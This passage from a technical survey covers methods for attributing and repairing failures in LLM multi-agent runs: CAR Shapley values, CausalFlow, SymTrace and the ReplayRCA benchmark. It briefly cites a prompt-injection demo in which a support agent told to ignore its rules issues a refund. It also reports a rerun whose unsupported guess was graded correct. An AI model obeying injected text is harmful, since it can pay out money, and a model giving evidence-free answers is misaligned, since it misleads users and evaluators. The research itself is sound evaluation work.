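If "feasible" means "possible with these agents", this is the same step that CAR's rule would find with unlimited replays. Failure is inevitable after step t when Vₜ is zero. The first step where Vₜ is zero is also the last step where a redraw could have led to success.

However, Chen and colleagues add a rule about roles. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier that is supposed to catch it two steps later misses it, they attribute the failure to the verifier, because the run was recoverable until then. This rule seems to apply even if the verifier would have missed the mistake every time, in which case CAR would find no effect at the verifier's step.

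The table applies the three definitions to variants of the three-step bus run. The definition in the first results column requires the step to be faulty in itself, as RAFFLES does. In every row but the last, the searcher finds the current timetable 60 percent of the time.

| Variant | Earliest faulty step whose correction rescues the run | Latest step whose redraw can rescue it | Earliest step after which failure is inevitable |
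|---|---|---|---|
| The coder checks the file 30 percent of the time | Searcher | Coder | Coder |
| The coder never checks, and checking is not its job | Searcher | Searcher | Searcher |
| The coder never checks, although its instructions require it | Searcher | Searcher | Coder, by the rule about roles |
| As in the row above, and the orchestrator forgot to ask for 2025, which would have led the searcher to the right table | Orchestrator | Searcher | Coder, by the rule about roles |
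| The searcher always opens the archive page, and the coder never checks and does not have to | Searcher | None | Orchestrator, by the formula |

In the fourth row, each definition leads to a different agent, and a developer could sensibly fix any of the three. In the last row, the run could never have succeeded with these agents, so the formula selects step 1, even though the request was fine.

Taken literally, the formula also has the opposite problem. A model that samples its words at random has a tiny chance of recovering almost until the final answer, so failure would rarely be inevitable before the last step. The annotators labeled the runs by reading them, presumably using common sense instead of applying the formula literally. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

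Chen and colleagues also tried using replay to help find the labeled step. A model read the run, proposed up to three suspected steps, and described what each should have produced. The researchers then replayed the task, changed the prompt at the suspected step to steer the agent away from the mistake, and observed the next three steps. Step-level accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, or about seven more runs out of 220. Agent-level accuracy rose only slightly, from 65.9 to 66.7 percent.

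The replays stopped after three steps because many of the failures came from the design of the system, so even a good correction often did not lead to success. Longer replays also added more unrelated randomness. Three steps is a reasonable length for checking whether a local mistake has gone away, but it does not show whether the correction would have made the run succeed or whether failure was inevitable.

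The definitions also identify different steps in real runs. In the coding-agent failures studied by Shen and colleagues, the point of no return came a median of six steps after the step with the largest drop. In 30 of 47 failures, no step accounted for even half of the loss, so it makes little sense to look for a single responsible step in those runs. Even the full measuring procedure found the exact step with the largest drop in only 28 percent of simulated repetitions.

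*PIVOT* (2026), a method for repairing agent runs, looks for the last step from which a resumed run can still succeed. This "lock-in point" fell in the middle of the run in 14 of 20 cases, at the first step in four and at the last in two. With a single attempt per step, Claude 4.5 Opus came within one step of the majority label in 63 percent of cases.

Other papers use a different definition or combine two. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to failure, and expects this step to sometimes come before the labelled decisive error. *CORRECT* (2025) describes a decisive error in two ways, as an error that makes success impossible and as the earliest step whose correction brings success, but these two descriptions fit different agents in the first row of the table.

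### When two steps share the blame

When the coder sometimes checks the file, the bus run fails only if the searcher brings back an old table and the coder doesn't notice. For easier arithmetic, suppose each mistake happens 30 percent of the time, independently of the other. If both agents choose afresh, the run fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one mistake stays in place and the other agent chooses afresh, the probability is 0.3. If both mistakes stay in place, the run is certain to fail, so together they raise the probability of failure by 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

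The effect attributed to one step depends on what happens to the other. If the coder's mistake stays in place, the searcher's mistake raises the probability of failure from 0.3 to 1, an effect of 0.7. The coder's mistake has the same effect if the searcher's stays in place, so the two effects add up to 1.4, which is too much. If the other agent chooses again, each mistake raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.3, and the effects add up to only 0.42. As mistakes become rarer, the two totals approach 2 and 0, the figures Shah gives for this kind of failure.

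CAR's single-step estimates also add up to too much because they can count the same effect twice. Redrawing the searcher's step also redraws the coder's and has an effect of 0.91, while redrawing only the coder's step has an effect of 0.7.

The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, averages over these cases. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in the set S keep their original actions and the others choose afresh. The experimenter puts the steps in some order, fixes them one at a time, and records how much each raises v. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders:

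φᵢ = average of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], where S contains the steps that come before i in the order

Each agent in the example gets (0.7 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91. Shares always add up to the total, because the contributions in any single order do.

A long run has too many possible orders to try them all, so CAR samples some at random and pairs each with its reverse to reduce noise. It re-estimates v(S) each time. Reusing an earlier estimate would take less compute but would hide part of the randomness and make the intervals too narrow.

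With real agents, a step that is held fixed may not fit one that is chosen again, and the formula doesn't show this. To hold the coder's step while the searcher chooses again, CAR has to insert the old script into a run with a new table. The script may refer to columns that the new table lacks, which can make the run fail. It is hard to know how to divide the blame for such a failure.

### Two synthetic tests, and evidence from real replays

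Shah validated CAR on two small artificial models whose causes he had built in. In the first, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the single-step method identified that step. In the second, the outcome was bad only if two steps both failed. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. They summed to 0.909, and the exact total was 0.91. The third step's estimate must have been between about 0.01 and 0.03, given the rounded figures.

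These tests show that the code computes what it should, but the steps in both models are simple random events, and neither model includes a language model, a long conversation or a tool. Shah also demonstrates CAR on a customer-support agent that reads a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a refund. CAR identifies the step where the agent decides to pay, one step before it calls the refund tool, as the cause. That seems right, but it is a single example with simulated tools.

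Real replays are noisier. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) replayed 172 steps from 43 runs by one agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step, Zhang tried the original action and four alternatives, with 16 continuations for each action, then repeated the whole experiment with fresh random draws, for 27,520 continuations in all. The effect of the original action, compared with the average alternative, was distinguishable from zero at only 3 of the 172 steps.

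The two rounds agreed fairly well on the size of the effects, with a correlation of 0.74, but much less on their order, with a rank correlation of 0.33. The order was more stable within single runs, with a median rank correlation of 0.60, although Zhang could compute this for only 29 of the 43 runs.

Zhang re-ran the original action instead of treating its recorded outcome as certain, so the comparison is close to the one with a placebo. CAR's effects include everything that happens after the step, so they would more often be distinguishable from zero, but they also need the point-of-commitment rule.

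In a second test, Zhang tried to repair 30 failed runs. He used a score, such as the agent's own confidence, to choose a step in each run, then used a first round of replays to choose the best of four alternative actions at that step. In a second round, the chosen actions raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over re-running the original action. The gain over applying the same procedure at a randomly chosen step was only 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having several alternatives to choose from, regardless of the step.

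*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave Shapley values a larger test, on whole agents. It changed or removed agents in real teams on four benchmarks and compared Shapley values with the simpler method of changing one agent at a time. The two methods usually ranked the agents similarly. The rankings differed on WorkBench, a set of office tasks, because two of the agents had the same role and removing either one made almost no difference. Even so, using either method's ranking to decide which agents to change gave nearly the same results. The extra replays that Shapley values require may therefore be hard to justify for choosing what to fix, although these results are averages over many tasks and don't explain single failures.

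### CausalFlow: trying a correction at every step

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, return to written corrections but test every step except the last, without first choosing a suspect. They study single agents. For each step sᵢ, a model writes K = 3 small corrections, and the *causal responsibility score* is

CRS(sᵢ) = 1 if at least one of the K corrected runs succeeds, and 0 otherwise

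Despite its name, the score does not measure a degree of responsibility. A useless correction can also easily score 1 by chance. If a run recovers on its own 10 percent of the time, a useless correction gets three tries and scores 1 with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, compared with 2.8 percent under DoVer's rule. With ten steps whose corrections are useless, at least one would score 1 in 96 percent of runs, if the replays were independent.

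Among successful corrections, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the least. It compares the old and new text position by position:

minimality = (m / L) × (1 − d / 2L)

Here m is the number of positions with the same token, L is the length of the longer text and d is the difference in length. If each word counts as one token, changing the search "city bus ridership table" to "city bus ridership table 2025" gives a score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Putting "2025" at the front instead gives a score of 0 because every other word shifts by one position, though a person would call the two edits equally small.

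The bigger weakness is that CausalFlow often doesn't run the agent after the edit. When no program can execute the later steps, a language model predicts the outcome instead.

| Benchmark | Outcome after the edit | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Predicted | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | Executed | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| SealQA Hard (web research) | Predicted | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
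| MedBrowseComp (medical web research) | Predicted | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |

Therefore, 354 of the 555 repairs rest on predictions. (GSM8K is listed as executed in one sentence of the appendix, but as predicted in the descriptions of the experiments and their running time.) MBPP, the executed benchmark, also has the fewest places to look for the cause of a failure, since a run contains little more than a plan, one program and a test. The self-correction method Self-Refine repaired 80.3 percent of the MBPP failures, though with larger edits.

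Bonagiri and colleagues audited 30 repairs from each of the two web benchmarks by hand. Excluding unclear cases, they accepted 90.9 percent of the repairs on SealQA Hard and 86.2 percent on MedBrowseComp, which lowers the repair rates to 19.9 and 38.4 percent. They also report a precision of 68 to 84 percent for steps with a score of 1. But they define a correct detection as a step where some correction succeeds, which is also the condition for scoring 1, so the precision should be 100 percent unless they checked the steps again with new replays or predictions.

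The prompts used to write the corrections include the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the share of corrections that succeeded on SealQA Hard from 62.6 to 41.4 percent, so some of the successful ones may have relied on the answer rather than on a repair of the reasoning.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also has a model judge whether a repair would have worked, on the grounds that the Who&When labels come from expert judgement too. Such predictions can be badly wrong. Lu and colleagues asked models to predict whether a team would succeed with certain agents removed, then ran the reduced teams. On PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft planning tasks, the predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly because the models predicted success for teams that failed. GPT-5.4 was no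 better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Removing an agent is a bigger change than editing a step, so CausalFlow's predictions may be more accurate, but if they also overestimate success, its repair rates will be too high.

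## SymTrace: telling a repair from a lucky second attempt

A common way to repair a failed agent run is to restart the task, perhaps with criticism of the first answer, and count a correct answer as a repair. In *Repair or Resample?* (August 2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues asked whether such methods fix the recorded failure or whether the system merely succeeds on another try.

To tell a repair from a lucky second attempt, the researchers built SymTrace, which logs and replays runs, and collected 536 failures in a dataset called SymFail.

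### Rebuilding a run from its recorded answers

DoVer saves and reloads the state of every agent, whereas SymTrace restarts the program and feeds it the same answers it received the first time.

During the original run, SymTrace logs each request to a language model with its reply, and each tool call with its result. It stores the log as a bundle

S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

where T is the task, s₀ the starting state and c the settings. G records which events depend on which, O is the order in which they happened, and R holds the requests and answers themselves.

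Suppose an experimenter wants to replay the bus run from step 4, where the coder drafts the script. SymTrace restarts the team and intercepts the orchestrator's first request before it reaches the model. If the request matches the first one in the log in both content and order, SymTrace returns the recorded reply, and the program continues as if the model had just answered. SymTrace also returns the recorded result for the searcher's download. If a request differs from the log, SymTrace stops the replay and reports the mismatch, without looking further down the log for a better match.

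When the program reaches step 4, SymTrace can add advice to the coder's request:

q̂ₖ = qₖ ⊕ Δ

Here qₖ is the original request and Δ is the advice. From this point on, the model and the tools run live. Without advice, the model samples step 4 again, as in Causal Agent Replay's do_resample.

Before the chosen step, SymTrace guarantees that the agents see the same messages and tool results in the same order, and that the program makes the same decisions. This holds if the program always behaves the same way when it gets the same answers, and if the log records everything that affects the program. SymTrace guarantees nothing about the chosen step or anything after it.

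Replaying recorded answers does not restore files or other state outside the program, and neither does restoring only a conversation. Luan and colleagues say that someone must reset or restore this state, but they did not exclude failures that depend on it. In 70 of their 200 tasks, the agents have to change something on a website.

### The failures in SymFail

Of the 200 tasks, 33 come from AssistantBench and 167 from the hard subset of ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, which tests agents on self-hosted copies of an online shop, the code-hosting site GitLab and other websites. The researchers ran each task once with AG2, once with Magentic-One and once with CrewAI, a framework in which agents with fixed roles work in a sequence or a hierarchy. Of the 600 runs, 64 succeeded and 536 failed. Every agent used deepseek-v4-flash at temperature 0, although the researchers could not confirm which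 version of the model the hosting service was running.

Three annotators read each failed run and marked the earliest step with a correctable error connected to the failure. They also assigned one or more of four symptoms: the agent broke a constraint of the task, repeated itself without progress, carried on despite an unresolved error, or acted in a way that contradicted its plan or the result. A fourth annotator then decided the final label. The first three chose the same step in 74 percent of the runs, which is high for this kind of work, but many of the runs are short. In 100 runs, the final combination of step and symptoms matched none of the three original proposals.

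Like the Who&When annotators, they did not test whether correcting the labelled step would have made the run succeed, so that step may not be the decisive error.

Some of the failures also had little to do with the agents' decisions. In one example, an agent had to find the refund due for orders cancelled in February 2023. It tried to open the shop, but its instructions contained a placeholder instead of the web address. The agent put "https://" in front of the placeholder, failed again and answered 58.99 instead of the correct 406.53. In another example, a CrewAI agent invented two products and their prices, then noted that it would need to visit the shop's administration page to get the real ones, but that page's address was also a placeholder. According to ServiceNow's *Configuration* guide, whoever runs the benchmark has to map these placeholders to real addresses.

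Luan and colleagues do not report how many of the 462 WebArena-Verified failures had this problem. The number matters for all their results, because no advice can help an agent reach a shop that it has no access to.

### How often the same failure comes back

For each failure, the researchers reran the task three times from the beginning and replayed it three times from the labelled step without advice. A language model then judged whether each new run had failed in the same way as the original, with the same kind of mistake at a corresponding point.

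| | Full rerun | Replay from the labelled step |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure, averaged over all attempts | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

So about a third of the full reruns did not reproduce the original failure, even at temperature 0. Other experiments have found similar instability. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents that build web projects, 11.5 percent of one model's tasks and 12.7 percent of another's succeeded in one of two identical runs at temperature 0 and failed in the other. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers 60,000 agent runs, reports that temperature 0 never reduced the variation between repeated evaluations and sometimes increased it.

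Replay did better than rerunning, but it still failed to reproduce 19 percent of the failures. The reconstruction was not at fault, since all 6,159 replayed events matched the log. Replays averaged only 3.8 events, counting an agent's action, a tool call and the tool's result separately. In 71 percent of the runs, the prefix contained just two or three events, so a replay differed little from a full rerun. Replay raised the average recurrence rate by 9.8 percentage points in those runs, by 17.8 points in runs with four to eight events in the prefix, and by 25.7 points in runs with nine or more.

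The rest of the run could still change. On one task, AG2 gave three different unsupported answers after three identical prefixes, without calling any tool before answering. On another, Wikipedia returned HTTP status 200 (success) for the original request but 429 (too many requests) for the replay, so the agents faced a different problem from the one in the recorded run.

The researchers also checked 72 of the judge's decisions by hand and found five errors and three unclear cases, which they estimate correspond to 3.3 and 3.7 percent of all decisions. In all five errors, the judge missed a recurrence, so the true recurrence rates are probably a little higher. Errors on this scale would explain only part of the gap.

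If every failure had the same 67.97 percent chance of recurring in a full rerun, only 31.4 percent would recur three times in a row. The table shows 41.42 percent, so some failures must be much more persistent than others. For replays, the same calculation gives 52.7 percent, which almost exactly matches the observed figure, as if all the failures were equally persistent. That is surprising, because an agent with no address for the shop should fail in much the same way every time. A judge that misses recurrences at random could be part of the reason.

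### Rerunning failed and successful runs

Luan and colleagues next tested three methods that repeat the whole task, each with up to three attempts per failure. The simplest reruns the task without guidance. Self-Reflection shows the system its failed answer and asks it to consider what went wrong before trying again. Critic-Agent also shows the failed answer, with a fixed instruction to check assumptions and evidence. None of the three uses the record of the failed run.

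Full reruns rescued 6.90 percent of the failures, Self-Reflection 4.29 percent and Critic-Agent 3.73 percent. The differences were not statistically significant on any of the three systems, so there is no evidence that the criticism helped. However, the criticism was very general, and a critic that had read the whole record might have done better.

An accepted answer can be a poor sign of repair, as one of the full reruns shows. The task was to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. CrewAI's original run failed because the text it extracted from the weather pages did not contain the observations, which were also missing in all the later attempts. Self-Reflection and Critic-Agent replied that they could not determine the rate. The unguided rerun answered 30 percent, noting that it relied on general historical patterns, and passed because 30 percent happens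 to be correct.

This guess had a realistic chance of being right. The period covers ten years, so the rate has to be a multiple of ten percent, and anyone who knows Chicago's winters can rule out several of the eleven possibilities. The prompt also called for only a final answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed, which encourages an answer without evidence. An evaluator that checks only the number rewards the guess and fails the two methods that correctly reported that data was missing.

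The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each. Slightly more than half of these reruns failed (85 of 162), and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

Web tasks seem especially unstable. When Huang and colleagues restored successful runs and continued them without correction, the deep-research system MrlX succeeded again in 40.2 percent of replays, close to the rate for Magentic-One. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, all five set-ups succeeded again in 82 to 100 percent of replays.

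The reruns of successful runs also provide a check on the 6.90 percent. If reruns use the same conditions as the original runs, flips from success to failure should be as common as flips from failure to success, because the order of the two runs is arbitrary. Successes made up 10.7 percent of the original runs, and 52.5 percent of their reruns failed, so about 5.6 percent of all pairs should go from success to failure. If as many go from failure to success, a single rerun rescues about 6.3 percent of the failures. Three reruns should rescue more. For example, if some tasks never succeed and the others succeed 47.5 percent of the time, three reruns would rescue about 11 percent of the failures.

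This estimate is rough because it relies on only 54 runs, but the number of model calls also suggests that something went wrong with the reruns. Full reruns rescued 37 failures, and the other 499 should have had three attempts each, which makes at least 1,534 attempts. Yet Luan and colleagues recorded only 1,021 model calls. Either the log is missing some calls, or many attempts ended before any agent called the model. The researchers counted runs that stopped because of a technical error as unsuccessful repairs, so the 6.90 percent rescue rate may well underestimate what three working reruns can achieve.

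### Advice at a suspicious step

The study's own repair method, Suspicious-Node Intervention, uses one replay per failure. It first applies a set of rules to detect signs of the four symptoms, such as a repeated web address, a tool error, or an answer given without a successful tool call when the question required a tool. A language model then confirms or rejects each symptom the rules found, but cannot add new ones.

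SymTrace gives each suspicious step a score between 0 and 1, combining the language model's confidence, weighted at 0.55, with a formula that favours steps worth regenerating, weighted at 0.45. For example, an agent's decision in the middle of the run scores higher than its final answer, because changing the final answer leaves nothing further to repair. If a step scores at least 0.5, SymTrace can replay the run up to that step and add a message containing the symptoms, quoted evidence from the log and a request for the agent to revise its decision.

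Unlike DoVer and CausalFlow, this method does not use the correct answer to write its advice.

For comparison, the researchers replayed each failure once from a random step and once from the last step, adding only a general request to re-check the task and correct any problem.

| Method | Attempts | AG2 | CrewAI | Magentic-One | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 1 | 0.58% | 1.63% | 1.66% | 1.31% |
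| Random step | 1 | 2.34% | 4.89% | 3.87% | 3.73% |
| Critic-Agent | up to 3 | 4.09% | 2.72% | 4.42% | 3.73% |
| Self-Reflection | up to 3 | 4.68% | 2.17% | 6.08% | 4.29% |
| Unguided full rerun | up to 3 | 8.19% | 3.80% | 8.84% | 6.90% |
| Suspicious step | 1 | 16.37% | 25.00% | 18.78% | 20.15% |

The suspicious-step method rescued 108 of the 536 failures and ranked first on all three systems. Its lead over full reruns was smallest on AG2, at 8.2 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.8 to 14.6). The method would still be clearly ahead even if working reruns could rescue 11 percent of the failures.

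Luan and colleagues call this comparison conservative because their method had one attempt and the reruns had up to three. It is less conservative when measured in model calls, because the suspicious-step replays used 1,328 recorded calls, about 30 percent more than the full reruns. The replays rescued 81 failures per thousand calls, compared with 36 for the reruns, so their advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.9 to 2.2.

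Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot show whether the choice of step or the advice made the difference, because the random-step replays changed both. As with REFLECT's patches, specific advice might help at many different steps. In the bus run, a general request to re-check the work might also be enough if it reached the coder just before the script ran. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to try the general request at the suspicious step and the specific advice at a random one. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) includes a control of this kind for a different repair method, comparing advice that fits the diagnosed failure with generic advice and with advice meant for another kind of failure.

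Other work offers only weak evidence that a local correction helps on web tasks. Huang and colleagues found that corrected replays rescued between 23.0 and 46.2 percentage points more failures than unchanged replays in four of seven set-ups, all four using mathematics or multiple-choice questions. Web and research tasks showed no clear gain for Magentic-One or for MrlX, where the difference was −3.7 points. Those corrections replaced the faulty step without adding advice, so SymTrace's advice may have worked better, but a gain on web tasks as large as SymTrace's still needs an explanation.

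### Recorded failures and fresh runs

The main text describes a controller that watches an "ongoing" run and suspends it when a suspicious step appears. This could be misread to mean that the method starts a fresh run for each task, which would give it the same problem as a full rerun.

The appendix makes it almost certain that the researchers used the recorded failures rather than fresh runs. The algorithm starts from a stored bundle and a list of suspicious steps, and all 536 failures have a step that scored at least 0.5. Some fresh runs would probably have succeeded unaided or had no step that reached the threshold. It is less clear which step the researchers chose when several qualified. The algorithm takes the first one in the run, but a later analysis of the threshold refers to the highest-ranked one.

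The experiment therefore tests repair after a known failure. Luan and colleagues did not try the method on successful runs, so their results do not show how it would work as a live monitor. Huang and colleagues found at least one local error in 54.3 percent of the successful runs they examined, so a monitor that reacts to errors could interrupt many runs that would have succeeded anyway. Some of those interruptions would probably do harm, given how often a successful web run fails on a second attempt.

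SymTrace also doesn't report how many of the 108 rescued runs had the evidence for their answers. The Chicago rerun would have counted as a repair under the same rule. The suspicious-step method may be less prone to lucky guesses, since one of its rules looks for answers without tool evidence, but confirming this would require checking the 108 records.

Luan and colleagues ran 1,608 replays without advice from the labelled steps and reported how often the same failure recurred. They did not separate the other replays into successes and new failures, so their results don't show how often a run recovers when the agent merely chooses the labelled step again. To measure what the advice adds at the suspicious steps, they would need a comparison there too, such as the paired placebo in *ReplayRCA*.

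## ReplayRCA: subtracting the successes that would have happened anyway

Unguided full reruns rescued 6.90 percent of the failures that Luan and colleagues collected, but a full rerun does not measure how often a run recovers from the step that a repair changes. *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark that Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis released in October 2026, measures that rate and subtracts it.

The benchmark scores models that diagnose failures. Such a model, the diagnoser, reads the record of a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. A program restores the run to just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the agent that failed, the worker, continue on its own. It does this five times, then runs five placebo replays from the same step with the worker's original action. The difference between the two success rates is the *causal repair* score:

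ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here t is the chosen step, a′ is the replacement and aₜ is the original action. Yⱼ is 1 if the j-th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k = 5. If four of the five continuations succeed after the replacement and one of five succeeds in the placebo, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or +60 points. A negative score means the replacement did harm. The score estimates the same quantity as the net gain defined by Liao and Liang.

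The diagnoser is told that the run failed but not why, and unlike DoVer's model, it never receives the correct answer. It also cannot pass advice to the worker, because the program deletes the free-text reasons attached to an action and shortens search queries and e-mails. A replacement can still contain part of the solution, such as the exact amount of a refund, but the diagnoser has to derive that part from the record.

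All the runs have a single agent, so the diagnoser has to find the step but not the culprit.

### A back office that a program can restore

The worker acts in OpsWorld, a simulation of an online retailer's back office with customers, orders, support tickets, internal documents, stock in three warehouses and an outbox. The worker has 15 tools for looking things up, issuing refunds, cancelling orders, sending e-mails, adjusting stock and declaring the task complete. The hardest level adds two more, for opening images and scanning QR codes.

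In one kind of task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries. The worker has to find the current policy among older ones, exclude promotional orders, deduct earlier refunds and avoid confusing the customer with someone of the same name. The other tasks concern product recalls and damaged stock. A program grades each run by comparing the final records with the expected ones, down to the cent for refunds, so grading does not rely on a language model.

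To restore a run, the program starts from the initial state, re-executes every action recorded before the chosen step, and compares each result with the record byte for byte. Unlike SymTrace, this method also rebuilds outside state, here the refunds and the stock. It works because each tool always gives the same result for the same state and arguments, which is not true of a live website.

Matching results would not prove that restoration is perfect everywhere. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a run resumed from an identical snapshot can still diverge from the original. Such a gap is unlikely in OpsWorld, because the whole state is one data structure and the tools are deterministic. The remaining randomness comes from the worker, which runs at temperature 0.7.

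### Keeping only failures that repeat

A repair can add little when the failure often goes away by itself. If a run recovers 60 percent of the time without a repair, even a perfect repair scores only +40. Canale and Soulis therefore looked for failures that repeat.

Their workers, nearly all of them from four small models, made 792 first attempts at tasks from the three hardest levels, and 124 of these failed without hitting the step limit or a technical error. The worker then tried each failed task twice more, and in 78 cases it failed at least once again. For these, the program replayed the worker's first irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, five times without changing it. The researchers kept the 62 failures that recovered in at most one of the five replays, half of the original 124.

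On average, the 62 failures recovered in 3.5 percent of these replays. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers used the same replays to select the failures. A run with a true recovery rate of 30 percent would still pass the selection test 53 percent of the time.

The selection makes the scores easier to interpret, but they apply only to stable failures. A diagnosis may be much less useful when the agent would often succeed on another try, and the benchmark cannot measure how much less. Unstable failures may also become more common as agents improve. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which solved 92 percent of a set of late-delivery tasks at the first attempt. In 210 attempts they found only three failures that repeated. These recovered in 60, 80 and 80 percent of the placebo replays, so none qualified. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash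 had produced 21 usable failures on the first 20 of the same 70 tasks.

### The refund e-mail

One of the 62 failures shows why the placebo has to start at the same step as the repair. The worker, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the last refunds at steps 39 to 42, e-mailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The checker found one fault, a missing or incomplete e-mail.

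| Step | Replacement action | Successes after the replacement | Successes in the placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |
| 43 | Send a different e-mail | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |

Nine of the 13 diagnosers chose step 43, and seven of them wrote an e-mail that led to success every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose step 42 and changed the refund, although the checker had found nothing wrong with the original amount. The worker could not take the money back, so every continuation failed.

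If the program had used the placebo from step 43 for both repairs, the harmful refund would have scored −20 instead of −60. If it had used the placebo from step 42 for both, the good e-mail would have scored +40 instead of +80.

The recovery rates differ because the steps leave the worker with different work to do. After step 34, it still had to issue the refunds correctly. After step 42, it had issued them and only had the e-mail left to send. The placebo at step 43 keeps the bad e-mail, so the worker succeeds only if it notices the problem and sends another. Five replays per step are too few to measure these rates well, and the difference between 0/5 and 3/5 is not statistically significant on its own.

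The placebo from step 42 also tests a retry of step 43, because the worker writes the e-mail again. Three of the five attempts succeeded, compared with one of five when the program kept the bad e-mail. Retrying step 43 would have gained about 40 points, half of what the best diagnosers gained. Causal repair subtracts the recoveries that happen despite the original action, but not the gain from resampling that action, which Causal Agent Replay's do_resample would measure. A developer also needs that comparison to know whether a diagnosis is better than a retry at the same step.

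An early repair lets the agent redo more of its work, so it generally looks more effective than it is unless it is compared with a placebo from the same step. In *ReplayRCA*, placebos succeeded 19 percent of the time when diagnosers chose a step in the first quarter of the run and 2 percent of the time when they chose one in the third quarter. Placebos at the final step never succeed, because repeating the last action reproduces the failed run.

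Liao and Liang found a similar pattern in ALFWorld, the simulated household. The original action led to success in 19 percent of replays from the earliest position they tested and in 8 percent from the latest. They also tried a rule that always inserts a planning program's recommended action at the earliest position. The rule came within 0.06 of choosing repairs with the agent's own replays when they measured success after the repair, but fell 0.14 short when they subtracted the placebo success rate.

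### Scores of the 13 diagnosers

Among the diagnosers, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95 percent interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3 (22 to 43). The table shows four of the 13 models and a baseline that replays the original action from a random step. The placebo column is the difference between the other two columns.

| | Success after the replacement | Success in the placebo | Causal repair |
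|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | 4.5% | +51.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 2.6% | +42.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | 11.6% | +36.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | 2.2% | +32.3 |
| Original action at a random step | 27.7% | 28.3% | −0.6 |

Subtracting the placebo reverses the order of the two middle models. Claude Fable 5.1 rescued slightly more continuations than Claude Opus 5.5, but it chose steps from which the worker recovered more often anyway.

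This reversal could be due to chance. Canale and Soulis compared all 78 pairs of models and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. They estimate that reliably detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 84 failures.

The scores also depend on the settings. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort because they would otherwise have used up the output limit before answering. With a larger limit and maximum effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4, which would put it fourth instead of last. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave no answer in seven cases, which counted as zero. It averaged +53.1 on the failures it answered, higher than Grok 4.7's score on all 62.

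None of the 13 models succeeded on any of five failures. A single action is often not enough when a run has several faults. The average score was +13.4 on failures with three or more kinds of fault, but +73.5 when the worker had left out a refund and the e-mail about it was missing or incomplete.

The random-step baseline succeeded 27.7 percent of the time, far above the 3.5 percent from the selection stage, probably because random steps often come before the mistake and give the worker a new chance to avoid it. Its causal repair is close to zero, as expected, because both sides of the subtraction repeat the same experiment. However, the interval, from −2 to 0, is suspiciously narrow. At this success rate, two independent sets of five replays per failure would give an interval of at least about ±4 points. The program stores continuations for reuse, so the two sides may have shared most of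 them. If so, the baseline confirms the arithmetic but does not measure the noise in the score.

Canale and Soulis also forced GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the last step of every run, while leaving it free to choose the action. Its score fell by 17.1 points (95 percent interval 6 to 28), from +45.2 to +28.1. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step is right 67 to 96 percent of the time in tests scored against labels, so a habit that does well in those tests lowers the score in ReplayRCA. Acting at the last step can still work, because some runs lack only one action at the end. When diagnosers chose the last step without being forced to, 90 percent of the continuations succeeded.

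A score based on labels would also have ranked the models differently. In place of a label for each failure, the researchers used the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this consensus most often, in 87 percent of cases, but came eighth in causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and causal repair was 0.43.

I would not read too much into that number. When the researchers ranked the models by repair on two random halves of the failures, the two rankings correlated at 0.47 on average, so even a very good label would match the repair ranking only loosely. Individual diagnoses that named the consensus step did have better repairs, averaging +48.1 points, compared with +30.5 for those that named another step.

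In a separate test of live supervision, each of five models could replace one irreversible action before the worker took it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored only +30.6 in this test on the same 62 failures.

### An effective repair need not be the original cause

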